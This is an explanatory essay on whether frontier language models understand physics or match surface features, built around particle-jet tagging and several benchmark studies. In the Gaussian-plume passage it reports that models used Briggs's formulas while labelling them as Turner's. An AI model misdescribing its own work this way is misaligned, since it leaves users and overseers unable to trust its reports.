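# Do frontier language models understand the physics behind scientific classification, or match surface features?

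## Particle jets and two ways to classify them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of it, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose ones at a given date. One of their uses is scientific classification, in which the model receives some measurements and answers with the class they belong to. A model can reach a correct answer by deriving what the physical process behind each class would leave in the data and comparing that with the measurements. It can also rely on surface features, which are properties that go with a label in familiar data, without regard to why they do. Researchers disagree about which description fits today's models better.

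In particle physics, a jet is a narrow spray of particles produced when a quark, a gluon or a heavy particle that decays to quarks comes out of a collision. Jets are a good test case because physicists have a well-tested theory of how they form and know exactly which particle started each simulated jet.

### How a collision makes a jet

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, two beams of protons travel at almost the speed of light and cross 40 million times a second. Some of the collisions produce quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons. These never reach a detector on their own. A quark radiates gluons, which radiate more gluons or split into pairs of quarks, and the cascade ends in hadrons, which are bound states of quarks. In *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging*, Qu, Li and Qian (2022) put the final number of particles at roughly ten to a hundred and say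 that the radiation obscures the traces of the particle that started the cascade.

The detector records particles, and software then groups them into jets. Kogler, Nachman and colleagues (2018), in *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider*, stress that no single definition of a jet exists, though nearly all LHC studies now use the same grouping rule. This rule gathers particles around the most energetic ones, out to a chosen radius $R$. The radius is an angular distance, $\Delta R = \sqrt{\Delta\eta^2 + \Delta\phi^2}$, where $\phi$ is the angle around the beam and $\eta$ measures the angle away from it. Transverse momentum, $p_T$, is the part of the momentum at right angles to the beam. Physicists quote both $p_T$ and mass in GeV (a proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV).

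Most jets start from a light quark or a gluon. Physicists call these QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks. A few jets start from a heavier particle, which can be a W, Z, or Higgs boson or a top quark. These particles decay almost at once, often to quarks. The decay products of a slow top quark form several separate jets, but those of a fast one travel so close together that they form a single jet.

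Jet tagging means classifying a jet by the particle that started it. Physicists need it because QCD jets outnumber the interesting kinds by orders of magnitude. According to Qu and colleagues, a tagger that rejects twice as many background jets raises an experiment's discovery potential by about 40%, which would otherwise take twice the data. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the two general-purpose detectors at the LHC, reports in *ATLAS enters a new era of jet flavour tagging* (2025) that its new network for recognising jets from bottom and charm quarks improved a key measurement in the search for pairs of Higgs bosons by 20%.

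### The JetClass dataset

Measured jets are not labelled "quark" or "gluon", as the ATLAS Collaboration noted in *DeParTing from tradition* (2026), so researchers use simulated jets to train or score a tagger jet by jet. The standard large dataset of simulated jets is JetClass, which Qu and colleagues released in 2022. It contains 100 million jets for training, 5 million for validation and 20 million for testing, divided equally among ten classes. The right-hand column below follows from the decays themselves.

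| Label | What started the jet | What the decay leaves |
|---|---|---|
| QCD | a light quark or a gluon | usually one hard core |
| Hbb | Higgs boson to two bottom (b) quarks | two cores, both with long-lived hadrons |
| Hcc | Higgs boson to two charm (c) quarks | two cores, with hadrons that mostly live less long |
| Hgg | Higgs boson to two gluons | two broad cores with many particles |
| H4q | Higgs boson to four quarks | four cores |
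| Hqql | Higgs boson to two quarks, a charged lepton and a neutrino | two cores and an electron or muon |
| Zqq | Z boson to two quarks | two cores, mass near 91 GeV |
| Wqq | W boson to two quarks | two cores, mass near 80 GeV |
| Tbqq | top quark to a b quark and two other quarks | three cores, one from the b quark |
| Tbl | top quark to a b quark, a charged lepton and a neutrino | one core from the b quark and an electron or muon |

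Every jet has a radius of 0.8 and a transverse momentum between 500 and 1,000 GeV. The files list each particle's energy, momentum, electric charge and type, and how far its track passes from the collision point. Jets contain 30 to 50 particles on average, depending on their class.

JetClass is cleaner than real data. It includes only heavy-particle jets in which every quark and charged lepton from the decay lies inside the jet radius, and it omits the overlapping collisions found in real events. The typical signs of each class are therefore more reliable than they would be in detector data, which helps any method that uses them.

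Qu and colleagues also built the Particle Transformer, a specialist tagger (a neural network that only classifies jets). It takes a jet's particles directly as input. Older methods, and most people, start from observables, which are numbers computed from those particles.

### The observables and what causes them

**Jet mass.** Add up the energies of the particles in a jet and, separately, their momenta as vectors. The mass follows from

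$$m^2 = \Big(\sum E\Big)^2 - \Big|\sum \vec{p}\,\Big|^2 .$$

A decay conserves energy and momentum, so if the jet contains everything a W boson decayed into, this sum gives the mass of the W. In practice the result is approximate, because the grouping misses some particles at wide angles and picks up stray ones. The detector alone blurred the mass by about 10% in a 2015 ATLAS study, *A new method to distinguish hadronically decaying boosted $Z$ bosons*.

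QCD jets have mass too, and more of it as their energy rises. Larkoski (2026), in *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning*, derives this from the way quarks and gluons radiate and supports a rule of thumb that the mass is about $0.2\,E R$. For a JetClass jet at right angles to the beam, that is 80 GeV at the bottom of the momentum range and 160 GeV at the top, so an ordinary jet can have the mass of a W boson or nearly that of a top quark without containing either. An ordinary jet's mass comes from soft or narrow-angle radiation, while a top jet's mass comes from the top quark itself, which decays into three energetic products.

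**Number of prongs.** A prong is one of the hard cores of energy inside a jet. To count them, Thaler and Van Tilburg (2010), in *Identifying Boosted Objects with N-subjettiness*, place $N$ axes in the jet and compute

$$\tau_N = \frac{\sum_k p_{T,k}\,\min\{\Delta R_{1,k},\dots,\Delta R_{N,k}\}}{\sum_k p_{T,k}\,R_0},$$

where $k$ runs over the particles, $\Delta R_{1,k}$ is the distance from particle $k$ to the first axis, and $R_0$ is the jet radius. If $\tau_N$ is close to zero, the energy lies along the axes and the jet has $N$ prongs or fewer. A large value means that at least one more is needed. Taken singly these numbers separate the classes poorly, because a QCD jet can also have a small $\tau_2$, and one with a diffuse spray can have a large $\tau_1$. The ratios do better. A low $\tau_2/\tau_1$ marks a W, Z or Higgs boson that went to two quarks, and a low $\tau_3/\tau_2$ marks a top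 quark. Combining the ratio with a mass window, Thaler and Van Tilburg could keep 30% of the W or top jets while letting through 1% of the ordinary ones.

**Particle count.** Gluons radiate more than quarks because they carry more of the charge that the strong force acts on. The corresponding factor is 3 for a gluon and 4/3 for a quark, a ratio of 9/4. A gluon jet is therefore wider and has more particles, and the particle count is the best single observable for telling the two apart. However, counts also rise with jet momentum, and simulated counts depend on the program used. Kogler and colleagues report that Pythia, which also produced the particles in JetClass, tends to overestimate the separation between quark and gluon jets, while Herwig, another simulation program, underestimates it. A typical count that a language model has memorized may therefore partly reflect the simulation software.

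**Displaced tracks.** Hadrons that contain a b quark live for about 1.5 picoseconds, long enough to leave the collision point before they decay. Their mean flight distance is $\beta\gamma c\tau$, where $c\tau$ is 0.45 mm and the relativistic factor $\beta\gamma$ is the hadron's momentum divided by its mass. A b hadron has a mass a little over 5 GeV, so at 50 GeV it travels about 4 mm on average. The tracks of its decay products then lead back to a point away from the collision. Charm hadrons live for 0.2 to 1.0 picoseconds and leave a similar but usually smaller displacement. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) explains that most b jets show both displacements because the b hadron decays to a charm hadron, which travels further before it decays.

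**Jet charge.** No one can measure the charge of a quark directly, but the hadrons in its jet keep a trace of it. Krohn, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Jet Charge at the LHC*, use the weighted sum

$$Q_\kappa = \frac{1}{(p_T^{\text{jet}})^\kappa}\sum_j Q_j\,(p_T^{\,j})^\kappa ,$$

with $\kappa$ usually between 0.2 and 1. The weighting favours the fast particles, which hold most of the information. With $\kappa = 0.5$ in a 400 GeV jet, a positive particle of 100 GeV adds 0.5 and one of 1 GeV adds only 0.05. For gluon jets the average is zero.

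The main use of jet charge in JetClass is to separate W from Z bosons, whose masses of 80.4 and 91.2 GeV are hard to tell apart when the measurement is off by 10%. A W has a charge of plus or minus one and a Z has none. But the ATLAS study of 2015 found that jet charge loses most of its ability to separate them when a sample mixes positive and negative W bosons about evenly, and the Wqq class contains both. Decay products also help separate the two, because 22% of the Z bosons that decay to quarks produce a pair of b quarks, and W bosons almost never do.

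### The opening-angle rule

One short formula ties several of these observables together. Suppose a particle of mass $m$ decays to two light particles that take the fractions $z$ and $1-z$ of its momentum. At small angles $m^2 \approx z(1-z)\,p_T^2\,\Delta R^2$, and therefore

$$\Delta R \approx \frac{m}{p_T\sqrt{z(1-z)}} .$$

An even split, $z = 1/2$, gives an angle of $2m/p_T$. Any other split gives a wider angle, so this is a lower bound. Physicists often use it as the typical separation too, as *Searching for New Physics in Hadronic Final States* (2023) mentions.

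For a top quark, with a mass of 173 GeV, the rule gives a separation of 0.69 at a transverse momentum of 500 GeV and 0.35 at 1,000 GeV. For a W boson, with a mass of 80 GeV, it gives 0.32 and 0.16. Both particles fit inside a JetClass jet of radius 0.8 across this range, but the top quark looks quite different at the two ends because its prongs are twice as far apart at 500 GeV as at 1,000 GeV. The rule is only rough for a top quark because it strictly requires two decay products of negligible mass, and one of the top quark's decay products is a W.

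### One top jet, classified twice

This example uses an invented jet with a transverse momentum of about 600 GeV and three prongs, A, B and C. Prong A contains several displaced tracks, and the jet has no electron or muon. For two light prongs, the pair mass is close to $\sqrt{p_{T,1}\,p_{T,2}}\;\Delta R$, which is used to calculate the last column.

| Pair | Transverse momenta (GeV) | Separation | Pair mass (GeV) |
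|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 250 and 200 | 0.50 | 112 |
| A and C | 250 and 150 | 0.54 | 105 |
| B and C | 200 and 150 | 0.46 | 80 |

The jet mass is 173 GeV, the square root of the sum of the three squared pair masses. If the particles lie on average 0.05 from their own prong, $\tau_3$ is about 0.06 and $\tau_2$ about 0.19, so $\tau_3/\tau_2$ is about 0.3.

Checklist matching means choosing a label by counting how many remembered signs of each class are present. The signs for Tbqq are a mass near 173 GeV, three prongs, displaced tracks and no electron or muon. This jet has all four. Hbb shares two of these signs, the displaced tracks and the absence of an electron or muon. QCD and Wqq share only the second, so the count gives Tbqq. The count doesn't depend on how the signs are related, so someone who had never heard of a W boson would get the same answer.

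Mechanistic reasoning means deriving what a physical process must produce and comparing that with the data, so that the answer changes correctly when the process changes. Here it starts from the decay of a top quark into a b quark and a W boson, which in turn decays into two more quarks. Two of the three prongs must then have a pair mass near 80 GeV, and B and C do. Together they carry 350 GeV, so the opening-angle rule puts them about 0.46 apart, which matches the table. The remaining prong, A, must come from the b quark, and it does contain the displaced tracks.

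An ordinary QCD jet could show the same pattern by chance, so the reasoning also has to estimate how often that happens. Larkoski estimates that each hard, wide-angle emission reduces the probability by a factor of about ten. Three prongs require two such emissions, so roughly one QCD jet in a hundred has them. A pair mass near that of the W adds only weak evidence, because with three pairs and a tolerance of 10 GeV, one of them matches by chance about half the time. About one in 200 QCD jets would therefore have both features, and fewer would also have a b hadron in the right place. That is rare enough to identify the jet as Tbqq if the ten classes are equally common, but not in real collisions, where QCD jets are vastly more common.

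Both routes lead to the same label. If they did so for every jet in a test, their accuracy would be identical, and no one could tell from the score which route a model had used, even if the model matched the best possible classifier.

Physicists have built working taggers of both kinds. Kogler and colleagues describe an ATLAS top tagger that requires a jet mass between 122.5 and 222.5 GeV and a value of $\tau_3/\tau_2$ below a limit that varies with momentum. They also describe shower deconstruction, which goes through the histories of radiation and decay that could have produced the observed jet, gives each a probability, and compares the total for a top quark with the total for an ordinary jet. In a comparison at CMS, the other general-purpose detector, shower deconstruction was the best single variable. *Finding top quarks with shower deconstruction* (2012), which introduced the top-quark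 version, shows how it could also measure the mass of the W boson. This is possible because the W mass is a quantity in the calculation, so changing its value changes everything that depends on it. A fixed jet-mass window doesn't contain the W mass as a quantity, so a person who knows the physics would have to choose the window again.

### Zero-shot tests and chance level

In a zero-shot test, a model gets no training on the task and no solved examples in the prompt. Zhang, Soualah and Amira (2026), in *Multitask Jet Analysis with Vision-Language Models*, ran two versions on JetClass, with jets drawn as images. In the strict version, the model received only a short question. In the other, it also received the ten allowed labels and the required answer format, but no class descriptions or guidance on jet physics. Without the list of labels, a model can fail because it lacks the class names,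 which has nothing to do with jets.

Chance level is the score expected from random guessing. With ten equally common classes it is 10%, and a model that answers "QCD" every time also gets exactly 10%. Scores from random guessing vary more on small tests. On 100 jets, guessing will usually score between 4% and 16%, but on the 24,000 jets that Zhang and colleagues used, it will usually score within half a percentage point of 10%. A score can also fall below chance if many answers name no valid class.

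*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) notes that language models train on so much text that many supposedly new tasks lie well within what they have already seen. This is plausibly true of jet tagging. Years of public papers describe its observables and their typical values, so a model may have memorized the checklist before it is given a jet to classify. A good zero-shot score would rule out practice on the task, but either checklist matching or mechanistic reasoning could have produced that score.

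### When the data are unfamiliar

The two methods give different answers when the usual signs no longer hold. Three visible prongs are a good sign of a top quark at 600 GeV. At 1,500 GeV, the W from the top's decay may carry 900 GeV, and by the opening-angle rule its two quarks are then only 0.18 apart. A prong-finding tool with a radius of 0.2 will probably merge them and find two prongs in the jet. Someone using a checklist that requires three prongs will reject the jet, while someone reasoning from the decay will expect the merger and allow for it.

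ATLAS ran into this problem even with shower deconstruction. *Performance of top-quark and $W$-boson tagging with ATLAS in Run 2* (2018) reports that the method missed many real top quarks at roughly 1,000 GeV and above, largely because a preparatory step with a fixed radius of 0.2 produced fewer than three prongs. The problem was in that step rather than in the physics of the calculation, and the physicists solved it by changing how they formed the prongs.

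Specialist taggers face a similar risk. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation $Z'\to t\bar{t}$ Search* (2026) tested seven taggers, all trained only on JetClass, on top jets in momentum bins reaching 1,600 GeV, although their training data stopped at 1,000 GeV. The taggers differed in how well they still separated top jets from background above 1,000 GeV, so their ranking within the training range was an unreliable guide to their performance beyond it. Momentum may not be the whole cause, since the share of fully merged top jets and the detector's response change with it. The study proposes training over a wider momentum range to find out.

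## The case that models match surface features

On the surface view, a language model that labels a jet correctly does so by checklist matching. Supporters of this view start from how the models learn. During training a model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to lower the loss

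$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word that actually came next. The loss falls whenever the model gives the right word a higher probability. How the model arrived at that probability doesn't enter the formula.

Physics papers and textbooks repeatedly list the signs of a top jet, so a model can learn to predict such sentences well. It can then recite the signs on request and apply them to a list of observables without representing a top quark that decays. The training text also contains derivations, but a model could learn to reproduce a common derivation the same way. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this position its slogan and describes a language model as a system that strings words together "without any reference to meaning".

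The usual reply is that training also rewards a model for representing the decay if doing so helps it predict new text about jets. The argument from text prediction also leaves out the later training of frontier models, which rewards correct answers to problems. The argument therefore shows that a model could do well on familiar physics by matching features, but only experiments can show whether it does.

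### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers had seen image classifiers rely on surface features well before language models could do physics. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement well, but gets them wrong when the shapes swap corners because it learned the positions.

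They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker visible on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. Test scans from the original hospitals could not have exposed this, because the marker and the disease were correlated there too. Similarly, testing a model on a jet with all the textbook signs cannot show whether it understands the physics or only matches the signs.

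The comparison with jets is limited because a top quark causes the jet mass near 173 GeV, whereas the metal marker had nothing to do with pneumonia. A model that relies on the mass is at least using a good indicator of a top quark.

People also rely on learned signs. Geirhos and colleagues compared shortcuts to the habits of students who learn by rote and pass the exam. Physicists do something similar when they use a tagger with a fixed mass window, and no one concludes that they don't understand top quarks. If relying on signs ruled out understanding, most working experts wouldn't understand their fields. But physicists can also reason from the decay itself when the signs stop working. To distinguish models from experts, proponents of the surface view therefore have to argue that models can't reason from the underlying physics, or that they don't notice when they should.

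### Mitchell on measurement

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is often cited on the sceptical side, mainly criticises how AI systems' abilities are measured. She argues in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) that AI systems have outscored humans on many tests of general cognitive ability, but that such scores are often a poor guide to what the systems can do in real settings. In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, she partly blamed AI researchers' neglect of well-founded experimental protocols. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals.

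Quanta Magazine's interview with her, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), brings up Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. Hans really did give correct answers, but when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, he usually failed. Pfungst found that Hans had been responding to small movements his questioners made unknowingly.

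According to Quanta Magazine, Mitchell holds that AI works through non-human cognitive mechanisms. This claim is weaker than the surface view, since a mechanism can be quite unlike a person's and still follow the physics. Her demand for controls also applies to failures, because a badly designed test can understate a model's ability as easily as overstate it. Her argument therefore supports the surface view only where someone has run the control and the score has dropped.

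### Collins on language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that human intelligence lies in groups rather than in brains. English belongs to the society that speaks it, and no single speaker controls how it develops. Each specialist science also has its own sub-language, which newcomers learn through immersion in the group's talk and activity. Collins thinks that language models mimic membership of these groups with enormous success, using the statistics of what people have written on the internet. But in his view frontier science also requires scientists to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, and to find new language for problems that no one foresaw.

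His example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that its supporters credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler also had to separate the data from the noise.

Little of Collins's argument counts against a model that labels jets. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including ones that people can't, when they work in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules. JetClass is such a space. He also sets aside what goes on inside a machine, because a perfect mimic of human intelligence would satisfy him. His argument applies better to the earlier work of deciding what counts as a jet.

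One can answer Collins with his own account of learning. He compares a person who joins a group to a thermometer, which takes on the temperature of its surroundings. A model trained on a field's papers has had some immersion in that field, and one that works alongside physicists every day could get more. Asked whether anyone can yet build a machine that completely mimics human intelligence, Collins answers "Not yet", so he doesn't treat the limit as permanent.

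### The same concept in words and in grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a control of the kind Mitchell asks for. Its test, PhysiCo, presents each of 52 high-school physics concepts, such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia, in two formats.

In the word format, a model receives the Wikipedia definition of a concept, with the name and closely related terms blanked out, and chooses which of four concepts it defines. In the grid format, the model receives three pairs of small coloured grids, each showing a before and an after, and chooses which of four concepts the changes illustrate. For gravity, the grids might show an object falling to the ground or following a parabola. Annotators drew 1,200 pairs for 400 questions and kept half of the questions for the final test. Models that accept only text received each grid as rows of digits, one digit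 per colour, and the others received images. Random guessing would score 25% on average in both formats.

| Model | Definitions in words (%) | Grids as digits (%) | Grids as images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 | 26.0 | – |
| Llama-3 8B | 88.5 | 27.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3 | 24.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | – | 31.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 29.5 | – |
| o1 | – | – | 42.5 |
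| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 43.2 |
| o3-mini | – | 46.5 | – |

Two open models that accept images, InternVL and LLaVA, scored below 29% on the grids. People scored 89.5%, 43 points above the best model. These participants had not helped design the test, and they could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they were unsure of. Another 200 questions used grids that had reminded the annotators of a physical concept, taken from ARC, an existing collection of abstract puzzles. People scored 77.8% on those questions, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 55.0%.

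GPT-3.5's results are the clearest evidence for the surface view. It identified nearly every concept from its definition, and human judges found no factual errors in the descriptions it wrote, but it did no better than guessing on the grids. A model that had learned little more than the words associated with a concept would perform this way.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar grid format explained the models' poor performance. GPT-4o identified the objects and what had changed with 86.7% accuracy on 60 sampled pairs, so it could mostly recognize what was in the grids. Solved examples about other concepts didn't help GPT-4, and extra training on grids left Mistral and Llama-3 close to chance. Having GPT-4o describe each candidate concept before choosing didn't help either.

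These checks don't settle what the grid test measures. Someone who understands inertia still has to guess that a few coloured squares stand for it. On images from the development set, which Yu and colleagues kept separate from the final test, GPT-4o recognised buoyancy and diffusion every time, inertia 7% of the time and light imaging never. Its scores may therefore depend as much on the drawings as on the physics. DeepSeek-R1 tended to work out an exact rule and use it to predict the second grid. That works for ARC puzzles, which follow exact rules, but fails for these looser drawings. Yu and colleagues think better prompts could reduce this problem.

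The newest model in the PhysiCo paper, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. No one seems to have published PhysiCo scores for 2026 models, so it is unknown whether they have closed the gap. Scores on the digit grids rose from chance with GPT-3.5 to 46.5% with o3-mini, and the gap has probably narrowed since.

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in models that accept images and text. The models had to work out physical quantities numerically in more than 3,300 cases, and they relied more on memorised knowledge of the world than on the video and text provided. The equivalent with jets would be a model that assumes a mass of 173 GeV because top quarks have that mass, whatever number the prompt contains.

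### Familiar formulas in the wrong conditions

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested much stronger models on 436 atmospheric science calculation problems from 13 textbooks. Each model had to answer with a short program, which the researchers ran, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference answer. GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode on scored 97.6%.

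Ran and colleagues' results are evidence against the simplest version of the surface view, that models recall the answers. When they changed the numbers in the problems, no model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. A year earlier, the models in *ABench-Physics* (2025) scored 19 to 28 points lower on its dynamic problems, whose conditions vary, than on its static ones.

But a model can handle new numbers and still choose its formula because the problem resembles a familiar one. To test for this, Ran and colleagues wrote 67 trap problems. In each, they changed one condition of a textbook problem so that the usual method gave a particular wrong answer, which they calculated in advance. A model that returned this answer had almost certainly used the usual method.

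One trap involves two balls of diameter $d$ that move towards each other on a frictionless surface, with their centres a distance $S$ apart at the start. The Earth's rotation bends their paths slightly, and the question is how fast they must go to just miss each other. The usual method assumes a very small deflection and gives $v = fS^2/4d$, where $f$ measures the local effect of the rotation. The exact answer is

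$$v = \frac{f\,(S^2 - d^2)}{4d}.$$

For balls that start far apart, the $d^2$ makes no difference. In the trap they start only two diameters apart, and the usual method gives a result that is 33% too high. Models still gave that result in 18 of 27 runs. Those 18 runs came from seven of the nine configurations tested (a configuration is a model with its reasoning mode either on or off).

Another trap problem involves the wind at 80° north and specifies a spherical Earth. Twelve of 27 runs returned the values for a flat surface. One of those programs listed the latitude and the Earth's radius as inputs but labeled them "not needed". A jet tagger that still requires three prongs at 1,500 GeV makes the same kind of mistake.

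Stronger models fell for the traps much less often. The weakest configuration failed 36% of the traps whose original problem it could solve, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning on, failed about 3%. The 3% figure somewhat overstates how well the strongest models do, because GPT-5.5 had proposed 62 of the 67 traps and Ran and colleagues kept only traps that a frontier model could solve.

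### The Gaussian-plume task

The study's most detailed case is about a smell. A factory releases 10 grams of trimethylamine an hour from a stack 10 metres high, on a totally overcast night with a wind of 2 metres per second. The task is to find how far downwind people can still smell it. In a Gaussian-plume model, the concentration across the plume follows a bell curve, and at ground level directly downwind it is

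$$C = \frac{Q}{\pi u\,\sigma_y\sigma_z}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the emission rate, $u$ the wind speed and $H$ the height of the stack. The widths $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_z$ grow with distance, at a rate that depends on how strongly the air mixes. The solver has to find the distance at which $C$ drops to the smell threshold, and the task specifies a standard set of values for the widths, the Pasquill-Gifford coefficients as published by Turner.

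On a clear night, the ground loses heat and cools the air just above it. This cold layer resists mixing, so the air is stable. Clouds reduce the cooling, so an overcast night counts as neutral. Given an overcast night, DeepSeek-V4-pro classified the air as stable because it was night. This is a very pure case of checklist matching, because the answer relies on a sign that usually holds and misses the stated condition that cancels it.

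Stronger models got the weather right but the coefficients wrong. Among the answers written in prose, 23 used Briggs's formulas instead of Turner's, and 21 of those labelled them as Turner's. These answers put the limit at about 0.47 km, while the reference answer is 0.54 km. Only two of the 48 program runs passed.

Ran and colleagues present the case as an illustration and are right to exclude it from their statistics on the limits of frontier models. Turner's coefficients are curves on a chart, and several published formulas approximate them. The reference answer uses one formula and the models used another, so the wrong distance doesn't show bad physics. The false label is a real fault, but in how the models described their own work. The mistake about clouds is better evidence of bad physics, though a person could get the correct answer without thinking about heat loss, by looking it up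 in Pasquill's table, which classes any night with more than half the sky under low cloud as neutral.

Errors on a problem about the Earth's rotation and effective gravity are harder to explain away, and the problem passed the researchers' screening for faulty questions. In 27 of 48 runs, the models treated the Earth as a rigid sphere and got exactly half the correct value. Only GPT-5.5 with reasoning enabled solved the problem in all three of its runs.

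Defenders of the models can respond by pointing to the 3% failure rate on the traps and to results such as a Gemini agent's perfect score on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, 2026). A system that only matched problems to stock formulas would have trouble with both the traps and the Olympiad problems. Physics students also misapply familiar formulas, and Ran and colleagues report no human scores on the traps, so we don't know whether the models made this mistake more often than students would have.

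## The case that models use the physics

Supporters of the mechanism view hold that a frontier model that answers a physics question correctly has usually worked out what the physics implies. They point out that frontier models now solve long problems whose answers no one has published, where memorized surface features would be little help. They accept that models sometimes apply a familiar formula where it doesn't hold, but add that many recorded failures turn out to be faults in the tests.

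### Problems without a published answer

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems from current theoretical physics whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. They collected 50, and a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. They gave the problems to language models connected to tools such as web search and a programming environment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and three weaker models solved between 21 and 34.

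One problem asks for the Page time of a black string, an elongated black hole. The Page time is when the entropy of the escaping radiation stops growing. A published paper solves a similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime, but this one is set in four dimensions. The solver has to rework the equations and solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where they become singular. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM-5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, the kind of mistake expected if models match surface features. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got the right answer, so their results correctly reflected the change in dimension.

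GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the organisers showed it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response pointed to subtle errors in those solutions, and the experts agreed. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who had written one of the faulty solutions, now runs about one of his old papers a day through the model to look for mistakes. It is hard to see how a system that only reproduced what physicists usually write could find these errors.

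Supporters of the surface view can reply that these are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also each solved 46 problems without web search, so they have memorised much of the literature. A model may therefore recall a method and adapt it. But physicists do that too, and adapting a method correctly requires more than recognising the problem.

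The study ran each agent only once on each problem in each condition and graded only final answers. Some contributors had also used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked.

### The Yale re-grading study

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated why frontier models had scored much lower on standard physics tests. The team, mostly at Yale University, took six widely used benchmarks (sets of test questions) and kept the questions that had no images and a definite final answer. They ran three frontier models on these questions and had physicists examine the apparent mistakes.

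The reviewers sorted these into three groups. They recorded a benchmark error if the question or its reference answer was defective, a grader error if the marking software had rejected a correct answer, and a model error only if the question was sound and the answer was wrong.

Some of the faults were elementary. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and got no credit because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which has the same value. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance, a speed or any timing data. The reference answer to an HLE-Physics question contains an arithmetic slip.

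For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed. Two students reviewed 196 of these and agreed on 71%, and a third review settled the disagreements. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked every selected question, whether or not the model had failed it, and fixed the flawed ones where they could. The official CritPt answers are not public, so the specialists derived their own.

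The scores below are averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt scores, which come from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis and are averages over five.

| Benchmark | Level | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol (%) | Claude Fable 5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | undergraduate | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| PHYBench | school to Olympiad | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
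| PRISM-Physics | advanced exercises | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| HLE-Physics | graduate | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | condensed matter theory | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | research | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reported that only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were genuine physics errors, and that scores had risen from as low as 30% to as high as 94%. The 12 of 250 figure is correct, but it covers one model on four of the six benchmarks. Of the other 238 cases, 143 were benchmark errors and 95 were grader errors. Across all six benchmarks, the reviewers found 19 model errors in 308 cases. The range of scores is less accurate. The lowest original score was 7.5%. The highest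 corrected score was 94.6%, on a benchmark where the same model had originally scored 13%.

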